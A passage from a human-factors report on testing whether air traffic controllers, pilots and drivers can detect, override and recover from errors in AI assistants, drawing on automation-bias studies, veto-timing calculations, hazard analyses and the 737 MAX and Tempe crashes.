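The MAHALO project followed up this work with machine learning. In its main simulations, controllers in Italy and Sweden received advice that matched their own style, the style of their group, or an optimised solution. The researchers also varied how much the display explained the advice, from a simple line showing the proposed route to a diagram with text. *Personalized and Transparent AI Support for ATC Conflict Detection and Resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) found no simple rule that more transparency makes advice more acceptable. A tower team can still copy the design,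 because it varies the explanation separately from the advice. If a new version of the Sequence Assistant improved both the sequences and the explanations, the team could not tell which improvement had led controllers to accept it.

Another European project, TAPAS, tested explanations combined with visual displays on two tasks: managing traffic flow and capacity, which is not safety-critical, and detecting and resolving conflicts, which is. Controllers worked with the prototypes for a week at different levels of traffic and automation. CORDIS quotes a project member on the "impressive user acceptance". Controllers will not benefit from a tool they refuse to use, but high acceptance would be a bad sign if some of the advice was wrong.

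### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In a common one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate 12 statements about a system, such as "The system is dependable", on a seven-point scale. The answers can help explain why people avoid a system or stop checking it. They can't show whether trust is calibrated, because that depends on how often the AI was right and what the operator did each time. An average rating of six out of seven might suit a system that is right 99% of the time but would be alarming for one that is right 70%.

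A pilot may correctly rate COMBI as right nine times out of ten and still be unable to tell which recommendation is wrong. Reviewers therefore need to record how often pilots accept right advice and, separately, how often they accept wrong advice.

In this invented example, two operators each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. For simplicity, rejecting wrong advice always leads to a correct decision, and rejecting right advice always leads to an error.

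| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 90 | 88 | 81 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 90 | 89 |

Operator A scores 90, which is higher than B's score, but A misses eight of the ten AI errors and B misses only two. Someone who accepted every AI output without checking it would also score 90, so A's checking does not raise the score.

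The scores treat every error as equally serious. Suppose instead that accepting wrong advice is *k* times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Operator A rejects 2 right recommendations and accepts 8 wrong ones, so A's total harm is 2 + 8*k*. Operator B's is 9 + 2*k*. B does less harm when

9 + 2*k* < 2 + 8*k*, or *k* > 7/6.

B is the safer operator if accepting bad advice is at least about 17% worse than rejecting good advice. In a tower, the gap is likely to be far larger, because rejecting a good sequence may waste a departure slot, while accepting a bad one may help to create a conflict on the runway.

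A more reliable AI makes A look even better. If 990 of 1,000 recommendations were right and both operators kept the same habits, A would make 970 correct decisions and B 899. A would still miss eight of the ten AI errors. But B would reject 99 good recommendations, compared with A's 22, so B's caution would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice were at least about 13 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. The right level of trust therefore depends on the consequences of each kind of error as well as the AI's accuracy. Before it sees the results, the team has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error.

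The assumption about rejected advice understates B's performance, because a crew who turn down a good airport will often choose another good one. A real trial should therefore score the final decision as well as the response to the advice. It should also include many more wrong recommendations, because if an operator accepts two out of ten wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate is about 3% to 56%.

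A questionnaire is still useful alongside these counts. Many pilots and controllers told Kirwan that one serious mistake would permanently break their trust and stop them using the AI. The team could ask for trust ratings before and after a seeded fault, then see whether people actually start to reject good advice.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Pilots may not check automation in the way they say they would. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 25 airline pilots flew alone in a simulator. The automation gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, although the pilots had indicated on a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself to establish a fire.

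About two-thirds of the pilots remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. This makes debriefs less reliable evidence than the simulator's recordings, because a pilot who says "I checked the temperature too" may be sincere but wrong. The pilots also missed about 55% of the automation failures that came without a warning, such as a command that did not load correctly.

The experiment had no group flying without automation, but Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students with and without an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). The students monitored gauges in a simplified flight task. Those without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events, while those with a usually reliable one responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to report.

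In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in professional two-person crews. Neither training about the bias nor display prompts to verify the automation had a detectable effect. COMBI's designers therefore can't assume that the first officer will catch what the captain misses, and a message such as "Please check this recommendation" may have little effect.

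These experiments are about 25 years old, and their automation gave warnings and carried out commands without giving reasons. A modern assistant can give reasons, which might make its errors easier to spot.

### Do explanations reduce overreliance?

One argument for explanations is that people can't check advice without knowing what it is based on. A controller who sees only a new number on a flight strip has to work out the whole sequence again to find a mistake. If the strip also shows "BAW faster than expected", the controller can check that one speed. Explanations may also teach operators where a system tends to fail. In their review, Theis and colleagues found that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase acceptance and trust.

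Explanations could also protect the operator. Kirwan describes a double bind in which a court might ask a pilot involved in an accident why they followed faulty AI advice or why they ignored good advice. A log of the reasons shown on the display would show what information the pilot had at the time.

A good explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

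Newer systems have the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how 308 people used a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

Other experiments show when explanations can help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 participants, mostly using mazes. An explanation reduced overreliance when it made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation that was as hard to follow as the maze did little to reduce overreliance.

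Designers can also make people think before they see or accept the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that such measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did in a study of 199 participants. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a team that chose its interface by satisfaction scores could reject the safest one.

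*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. Most participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks at a computer. Licensed controllers might do better because they know their traffic and can compare an explanation with what they see. But they also have less time, and they can grow used to an assistant over many uneventful shifts.

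Research with pilots suggests that AI could also give support before the recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares ways of helping 32 professional pilots with diversions. In one, the AI recommended airports; in another, called continuous support, it drew attention to relevant information throughout the flight. Continuous support helped pilots to think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. For COMBI, this could mean showing a closing runway or worsening crosswind well before the crew need to divert. They would then have their own view of the nearby airports and rely less on an explanation when deciding.

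Designers of a safety-critical assistant should include explanations but judge them mainly by the errors they help people catch. COMBI's explanations look promising by this measure because the crew can check a runway length or fuel figure against another source. The Sequence Assistant's single-line explanation could help just as much if the controller can verify it on the radar. An eloquent paragraph about how the AI weighed its priorities would be harder to check and might be more persuasive.

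### Better checklist questions

Most of Kirwan's items on explanation and trust cover the right subjects. They need an outcome that a team can observe.

| Original item, shortened | More testable question | Evidence for a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation give the reasons in operational terms? | Can operators predict how the advice would change if one input changed? | Correct predictions, well above the level expected from guessing |
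| Are uncertainty estimates available on request? | Is the AI wrong more often when its stated confidence is low, and do operators check more often then? | Accuracy and checking at each confidence level |
| Does the human trust the AI without over-trusting it? | How much wrong advice do operators accept, and how much right advice do they reject? | Both rates within limits set before the trial |
| Can the human query a decision? | Do operators accept less wrong advice with the explanation than without it? | Results from comparable scenarios, with the same AI errors |
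| Has the human seen examples of incorrect advice in training? | Can trained operators recognise wrong advice they have not seen before? | Results on new examples, mixed with correct advice |

The question about uncertainty has two parts because a confidence figure can be misleading. If the Sequence Assistant is wrong just as often at "95% confident" as at "70% confident", a controller who uses the figure to decide which sequences to check will check the wrong ones.

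Comparing decisions with and without the explanation takes the most work. The wrong advice should include errors the explanation exposes, such as an out-of-date runway length, and errors it hides, such as a closed airport that COMBI lists as open. Testing only the exposed errors would make the explanation look better than it is. Operators also need enough time to act on a doubt, or correct suspicions will count as failures.

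A trial of COMBI may have too few crews to show whether explanations help. Suppose 24 crews each receive one wrong recommendation, half of them with the explanation layer and half without it. If 8 of the 12 crews without the layer accept the bad airport and only 3 of the 12 with it do, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten if the explanations made no difference. The Sequence Assistant is easier to test because a controller may see dozens of sequence changes in a session. The team can include a few wrong ones without making the controller suspicious of all the rest, but the analysis must account for answers from the same controller tending to be alike.

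## Testing override and recovery from AI failure

A controller who doubts a new sequence still has to stop it and then keep the traffic moving. Pilots and controllers can switch off, reject or ignore all three HAIKU prototypes, but it takes a simulation to find out whether they do so when they should and soon enough.

### What an override needs besides a button

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 articles on the oversight of automated systems and found that researchers use "oversight" to mean nearly the same thing as "transparency". They argue that oversight also requires someone who knows enough to understand the system and has the power to intervene, including the authority to reverse a faulty decision. An operator with only seconds to respond must also be able to act in time and carry on without the AI.

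| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The control works | Use it in every mode, including when the AI is slow or has lost its connection |
| The person notices the error | Introduce wrong outputs and count how many the person spots unprompted |
| The person understands it | Ask afterwards what was wrong and which aircraft it affected |
| The person has authority to act | Read the procedures, then run a scenario in which a supervisor or colleague favours the AI's advice |
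| The person acts in time | Measure from the first visible sign of the error to the completed override, and compare this with the deadline |
| The person can continue without the AI | Leave the AI off for the rest of the session and score the work |

A weakness at any step limits how often operators can recover from errors. If the control always worked and operators succeeded at each of the five remaining steps in 90% of the cases that reached it, they would recover from about 59% of errors (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

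Authority is the easiest condition to overlook because the job description seems to settle who has it. A first officer may have the right to question an airport that COMBI proposes, but hesitate once the captain has accepted it. A controller may expect to have to justify a veto that delays a departure. Reviewers could ask the tower's managers what happens after a veto that turns out to be unnecessary. If controllers have to write a report each time, they will probably veto less often.

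The test should also check that an override lasts. Kirwan and colleagues walked through a case in which the controller disagrees with the Sequence Assistant and changes the order, and concluded that the assistant needs to adapt to the controller's actions. If it doesn't, it may propose the same change again 20 seconds later, and the controller will have to keep vetoing it while handling other traffic. The test should therefore continue for several minutes after the first veto.

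### The time budget

The operator has to detect the error, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, all before the deadline:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action ≤ time available

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives controllers 15 seconds to veto a change. The team introduces wrong changes in a simulator and times how long controllers take to respond.

| Stage | Average (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
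|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 3.2 |
| Diagnosis | 4 | 2.2 |
| Decision | 2 | 0.9 |
| Action | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole response | 12 | 4.0 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the times vary around the average. The four figures don't add up to 4.0 because a slow detection is sometimes followed by a quick diagnosis. If the stages vary independently, the squares of the figures add up instead.

Nearly one veto in four comes too late. The deadline is (15 − 12) / 4 = 0.75 standard deviations above the average response time, and about 23% of values in a normal distribution are higher than that. A team that looked only at the average would still pass the design, because the average response comes three seconds before the deadline.

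To reduce late vetoes to 1%, the designers would need a window of about 21 seconds (12 + 2.33 × 4). If the traffic doesn't allow that, they can use the table to decide which stage to speed up. A larger button that halved the action time would still leave 19% of vetoes late. A more noticeable alert that cut the mean detection time to 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5, would leave only about 4% late, because it would remove many of the slowest responses as well as lowering the average.

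The normal distribution is only an approximation, since a few people usually take far longer than the rest. A lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, gives about 20% late vetoes for the same average and standard deviation, but the window would have to be about 24 seconds to reduce them to 1%. A busy controller may also be slow at every stage, which would widen the spread further. With enough data, the team should count the late responses directly.

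The 12-second average also excludes controllers who never responded. If controllers miss one wrong change in five and veto 23% of the rest too late, 38% of the wrong changes take effect. The number of trials needed to estimate such a rate belongs in the safety argument.

### The Sequence Assistant's veto window

Kirwan describes the Sequence Assistant's veto window only as "a certain short period of time", and doesn't report how often controllers vetoed a change or how long they took. The published simulation results, such as the finding that some participants missed the arrows, are qualitative. Readers could look for the length of the window and the response times in HAIKU's second validation report.

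Until a reviewer has those figures, the answer to "Can the controller veto a wrong change in time?" should be "to be decided". The reviewer should also ask when the time limit for a veto starts and whether it pauses while the controller is talking to a pilot. If it starts when the assistant computes the change, any delay in displaying the change leaves the controller less time to veto it. If it keeps running during a call, the controller may have only a few seconds left when the call ends.

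A controller who fails to veto a faulty sequence may still catch the error before it becomes dangerous, because the sequence is only a plan and, in ordinary tower practice, each aircraft still needs the controller's clearance to land or take off. How much this helps depends on whether controllers check the runway and the radar before each clearance or get used to following the numbers on the strips. The simulation should therefore record both the veto and the clearance.

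Requiring approval for every change can be unsafe, because the old sequence stays in place if the controller does not respond. In the example with the fast British Airways arrival, the old sequence is the unsafe one, because it still has the KLM flight departing into a gap that no longer exists. The designers should analyse what happens under both rules when the controller does not respond. They could also keep the old order on the screen but mark the KLM departure as no longer possible, which would warn the controller without making the decision.

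CODA, the assistant for air traffic controllers, limits the use of a veto more strictly. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In the first, CODA only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for confirmation. In the third, it starts the action, notifies the controller and allows a veto. Even in the third mode, CODA handles only non-critical support tasks, and the controller keeps sole responsibility for separating aircraft and resolving conflicts. The paper covers the design and the controllers' requirements, not performance, so it can't show that the veto works. The limit to non-critical tasks is still a useful test for the Sequence Assistant, because its designers would have to explain why runway order is a suitable task for the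 system to act on unless the controller vetoes it.

### Finding failures with HAZOP and STPA

A team needs a hazard analysis before testing, because it will miss errors if it tests only the ones it thinks of. In HAZOP, a method engineers developed for chemical plants, the team goes through an operation one step at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "late", "more" and "other than" to identify possible deviations. The team then asks what each deviation would mean, what could cause it and what would stop it from doing harm.

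Kirwan and colleagues carried out a HAZOP on the Sequence Assistant but printed the results of their SHELL analysis instead. One of its scenarios was a lost connection between the assistant and the controller's screen. In a HAZOP, that scenario might look like this:

| Heading | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Step | The assistant sends a new sequence to the screen |
| Guide word | No |
| Deviation | The new sequence doesn't arrive, and the old one stays on the screen |
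| Cause | Lost connection |
| Consequence | The controller may clear the KLM flight to depart into a gap that has gone |
| Existing safeguard | The controller compares the strips with the radar |
| Action | Mark the sequence as out of date when the connection fails; test whether controllers notice |

STPA starts from the losses that people want to prevent and maps who controls what. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it is omitted, taken in the wrong circumstances, taken too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. This makes STPA well suited to finding joint failures, in which the person and the AI each behave reasonably but the combination is dangerous.

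Dos Reis and colleagues expected their STPA of COMBI to guide the design and also provide material for later certification, but had not finished the analysis when they reported on it in 2024. This is an invented entry for COMBI and its crew:

| Heading | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The aircraft runs off the end of the runway |
| Hazard | The crew land on a runway that is too short for the conditions |
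| Control action | The crew accept an airport that COMBI proposes |
| When it is unsafe | Rain has made the available stopping distance inadequate |
| How it could happen | COMBI uses an old report of a dry runway; the captain thinks the first officer has checked it; the first officer assumes COMBI would have excluded it |
| Safety requirement | COMBI shows the age of the runway report, and a named pilot checks the stopping distance before the crew accept |

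No equipment failed in this example. COMBI calculated correctly from the data it had, and each pilot had a reason to think the check was complete. A HAZOP could also find this problem, but the team would have to look beyond equipment faults.

Kirwan identifies two gaps that affect both methods. Analysts lack a good model of when a particular kind of AI is likely to fail, and they know even less about how people and AI systems fail together. He considers "complacency" a catch-all term that doesn't help a designer predict when the problem will occur. He also asks how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if the AI can fail and its users are likely to be complacent.

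The AI's test results can fill part of the first gap. CORDIS lists a HAIKU report that covers the accuracy of the project's AI models and plans for dealing with unacceptable performance. The Sequence Assistant's designers could take the landings where its predicted times were furthest from the actual times and work out what the controller would have seen each time. Those cases may include failures that no one at a HAZOP meeting would have imagined.

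### The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

The safeguard in the HAZOP table is that the controller compares the strips with the radar, which is an assumption about human behaviour. The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX included a similar assumption, which proved wrong.

The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional automation, not AI. It followed fixed rules and moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

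In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond immediately and correctly with the controls, the trim and, if necessary, a memorised procedure. It rated the hazard "major", two categories below "catastrophic".

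Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, a false reading triggered MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to identify the stabiliser problem amid these warnings, which the pilots in the tests had not experienced. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses.

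The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in one of the company's simulator tests, and judged the result catastrophic.

The Ethiopian crew found and used the switches that cut off electric power to the stabiliser trim. This override worked, but the crew then could not move the stabiliser back by hand and could not recover.

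Testers could easily repeat this kind of mistake with an AI assistant. FOCUS takes flight data from the aircraft's data bus, the shared channel between aircraft systems. A test team could display one false highlight in an otherwise normal cockpit and find that every pilot ignores it. But if a data bus fault caused the false highlight, the fault might also set off several ordinary alarms. The team should simulate the fault itself, with everything the pilot would see, hear and feel, and start timing from the first sign of it.

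### Turning hazards into seeded faults

To turn a hazard entry into a seeded fault, the team writes down what to change in the simulation, what the operator could notice, and the last moment when a correct response would still work. For the HAZOP entry, an engineer cuts the connection just before the British Airways flight speeds up. The controller can see the higher speed on the radar but gets no new sequence. The test measures whether the controller stops relying on the old order before clearing the KLM flight.

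For the STPA entry, the team gives COMBI an old runway report and puts the correct one among the messages available to the crew. The scenario should include both pilots, not just the captain, and let them divide the work as they normally would, because the hazard depends on each assuming that the other has checked.

The lost connection is an example of a silent failure, in which the AI stops working properly without warning. Charles Billings, who developed principles for cockpit automation in the 1990s, held that automation should not fail silently. Silent failures are hard to notice because the operator has to realise that something has not changed. A clock showing the time of the last update helps a little, but someone has to look at it. Fading the sequence on the screen automatically when updates stop would be better. The team should also test a partial failure, in which the assistant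 keeps updating but no longer tracks one aircraft, because a display that is still moving may appear to be working.

Plausible wrong advice is harder to simulate well. The HAIKU simulations produced mainly database errors, with no hallucinations or edge cases, and Kirwan expects designers to remove most of the database errors by TRL 9. That would improve the system but give operators less practice at finding mistakes, and the remaining errors could be more subtle. A sequence that sends two aircraft to the runway at once tests very little, since almost any controller would reject it. The team should include gaps that are only slightly too short, and record how small an error can be before controllers start to miss it. Automation bias is a particular risk because the wrong advice looks like the good advice before it. The team should also count unnecessary vetoes in the same sessions.

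A sudden loss of the AI is obvious, but it may leave the operator with more work than they can handle alone. The Sequence Assistant should help controllers make better use of the runway, so an airport might schedule more flights. Controllers may cope easily with losing the assistant at today's traffic level, so the team should test the loss at the highest level that the airport would accept with the assistant working. The team should measure how long controllers take to establish a safe order and how many aircraft they have to delay or send around.

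The difficulty also depends on how the person and the AI divide the work. Bonelli (2026), in *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation*, lists several ways to divide it in CODA, including giving the AI specific tasks or whole flights. A controller who has delegated a task still follows every aircraft, but one who has delegated whole flights may suddenly get back aircraft they know little about. In CODA's final simulation, with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025, a yellow circle marked each flight the AI was handling. If the AI fails, those circles should stay on the screen so the controller knows which flights to check first.

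### Checking that the backup is independent

A separate display can help with all these failures, but only if it relies on neither the AI nor the AI's data. If a COMBI crew checked a runway length on another screen that used the same faulty database as the AI, the two figures would agree and the crew would feel more confident in a wrong answer.

Kirwan raises a related concern about James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. AI could make the layers less independent, leaving a system with fewer real barriers than it appears to have. Reviewers can check for this by tracing each safety-critical value back to its source. For the Sequence Assistant, they should ask whether the radar distances on the screen come straight from the surveillance system or pass through the assistant first.

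The team can then corrupt each shared source in the simulator and see which displays change. If the backup also becomes wrong, it doesn't protect against that fault, though it may still help with others. A second screen that uses the same database would not reveal a wrong runway length, but it would let the crew continue if COMBI shut down.

A separate test is to hide everything the AI produces and ask the operator to carry on. HAIKU's designers built the Sequence Assistant into the controllers' normal displays, which saves them from looking at another screen. Because of this integration, someone also has to check what the displays still show when the assistant's numbers disappear. Controllers should be able to rebuild the sequence from the strips, the radar and the view from the tower.

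### Skill loss

Controllers can rebuild the sequence only if they still know how. Controllers in the HAIKU simulations said they would probably use the Sequence Assistant only part of the time, partly to avoid "skill-fade". They may end up using it more than they intended if it works well and the tower is short of staff.

Evidence from pilots suggests that the thinking involved in manual control needs the most attention. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. For a tower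 controller, the equivalent would be working out the order of aircraft, the task that the Sequence Assistant takes over.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The 19 experienced doctors studied found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

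Detection fell by about a fifth within months among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Colonoscopy is also not much like air traffic control. But operators must detect a problem before they can override an AI, so the result is a good reason to measure detection skill instead of assuming that experience will protect it.

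A tower could test each controller before introducing the AI assistant, then test them again without it after six and twelve months, using different traffic of similar difficulty. The tower should record how long controllers take to form a safe sequence and how many conflicts they miss. Giving the same tests to controllers at a similar tower that does not use the assistant would help separate skill loss from other changes.

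Newcomers may never learn the skills that experienced staff risk losing. Kirwan notes that future pilots who have never flown without AI will lack the unaided experience that today's pilots can compare with its advice. A training centre would have to teach new controllers to sequence traffic unaided before they first use the assistant, which could lengthen training when managers expect AI to shorten it.

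### Training people for AI errors

Kirwan's checklist covers whether people are trained in the AI's error modes and whether they have seen examples of its wrong advice in a simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no detectable benefit from training crews about automation bias. But in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who had experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked it more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail, though their checking was still incomplete. Experience of failures is therefore worth including in training, but it can't make up for a veto window that is too short.

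In *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) argue that pilots also need to practise with ambiguous AI behaviour, with no clear right or wrong answer. Pilots would learn to say aloud what doesn't match their expectations and to check or challenge the AI's recommendation. Ziakkas and colleagues argue that confusion about an AI can go unnoticed until safety margins have shrunk, whereas the surprises of older automation are often easier to identify.

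The argument is conceptual, with no data on whether such training improves recovery. It does address a problem that obvious faults leave out, which is that operators will often have to act before knowing whether the AI is wrong. But an instructor can't score a scenario without a right answer by counting caught errors. A sensible programme would use ambiguous scenarios to practise communication and checking, and seeded faults to measure whether trainees catch mistakes. It should keep some faults back for the final assessment so that trainees can't pass by remembering the examples.

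Refresher training has to use a simulator for practice at rebuilding a sequence in heavy traffic, with the Sequence Assistant failing at a moment the controller doesn't expect. A tower could keep the basic routine familiar by turning the assistant off for an hour each week, but managers would naturally choose a quiet hour, when controllers need the assistant least.

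## Adapting the checklist to cars, trains and ships

Kirwan wrote his questions for people who hold a licence, practise in simulators and follow an employer's procedures. Of these, a private motorist has only the licence, which may be forty years old. Train drivers, signallers and ships' officers are professionals like pilots, but they have different amounts of time to act and different ways of reaching safety when something fails. A remote supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles and see them only on a screen.

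| Operator | Training | Time to act | Fallback state | Crew size | Communication delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot or controller | Licence, simulator practice and regular checks | Seconds to about 15 minutes | Continue without the AI; an aircraft can't stop in the air | Usually two pilots; one or more controllers | Short, by radio |
| Car driver | One driving test; often no training on the system | Often a few seconds | Slow down and stop, preferably out of traffic | One | None |
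| Train driver | Licence, route knowledge and regular assessment | Seconds, but a fast train may need over a kilometre to stop | Usually stop, though not with a fire in a tunnel | One, sometimes with a guard | None in the cab; short by radio |
| Signaller or dispatcher | Formal training and assessment | Minutes to hours; seconds in an emergency | Hold trains at a safe place | One or several | Short, by radio or phone |
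| Ship's officer | International certificate and sea time | Often minutes, less in a narrow channel | Slow down, hold position or anchor, depending on the water | One or two on watch, with the master on call | None on board |
| Remote supervisor | Varies; standards are still developing | Whatever remains after the delay and the switch between vehicles | The vehicle has to reach it without help | One person for one or more vehicles | A fraction of a second, or a complete loss of contact |

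These are typical values, and a review team should replace them with figures for its own system. The fallback state, which a vehicle enters when it can't continue normally, needs much more attention outside aviation, because a car or ship may have to reach it with nobody ready to take over.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers usually describe road automation with six levels from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and a person has to take over when it signals. At Level 4, it can reach a safe stop by itself. These levels don't match EASA's, so you can't tell from "Level 2" on a car's approval papers whether the system would count as 2A or 2B in a cockpit.

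The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for many countries. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems and leaves the driver responsible at all times. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver disengages, the car gives warnings, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it stops.

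According to the regulation, this monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere, and drivers are likely to supervise a better system less. A "yes" to "Does the car monitor the driver?" is therefore weak evidence that the driver would notice a hazard. The team still has to put hazards in front of drivers who are looking at the road and count how many they miss.

The checklist's questions about training are harder to transfer from aviation to cars. Manufacturers have to provide educational material, but UNECE admits that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it. Kirwan asks whether users have seen examples of wrong advice. Most buyers would not have, and people who borrow or hire the car would be even less likely to. Designers should assume an untrained driver and test the system with people who have had no briefing,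 including older and less experienced drivers.

The regulation also prohibits manufacturers from using marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading. Kirwan had no reason to ask about marketing, since airlines don't choose cockpit assistants based on advertising. For a car, reviewers could show people the product's name and advertisement, then ask them who is responsible for watching the road.

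UNECE's rules for these systems are changing quickly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a proposed second series of amendments, which would cover manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from motorways, along with stronger monitoring and warnings. A UN working party adopted the draft, but Norway's representative objected that more hands-off driving could bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs. Reviewers should check which series of amendments applies to the car under review.

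UNECE's forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The rules also include a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The new UN Regulation No 185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The international motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

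### How long a takeover takes

UN Regulation No 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. When the car prompts the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins its own emergency stop. It also has to confirm that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as eye closure and head movement, from the previous 30 seconds.

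Ten seconds is longer than the average reaction time in most experiments. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average reaction time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet. But these studies generally timed the driver's first action, such as braking or taking the wheel, and a driver can do that before understanding the traffic.

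Saghafian and colleagues cite a much longer figure, about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. It comes from a 2019 review and probably goes back to experiments on how long voice commands continue to distract drivers of ordinary cars after the task ends. The longest effect in those experiments was 27 seconds, so it shouldn't be used as a general limit. The gap between 2.7 and 27 seconds shows why a team has to say whether it is timing the first touch of the wheel, a correct manoeuvre or full awareness of the traffic.

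For a Level 3 car, reviewers should also ask what happens when a driver never responds, because some drivers will be asleep or ill. The test should continue until the car has stopped, and the team should record where it stops. A car that follows its fallback procedure by stopping in a live motorway lane may still cause a crash.

### Testing the oversight questions: Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. An automated driving system was controlling the car, using AI to recognise objects and predict their movement. A paid test operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

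The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It predicted an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action to reduce false alarms, so the operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

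Kirwan's questions would have exposed some of the weaknesses, but not all of them.

| Question | Likely answer before the crash | What the crash adds |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person take control at any time? | Yes, by braking or steering | The operator has to know that control is needed |
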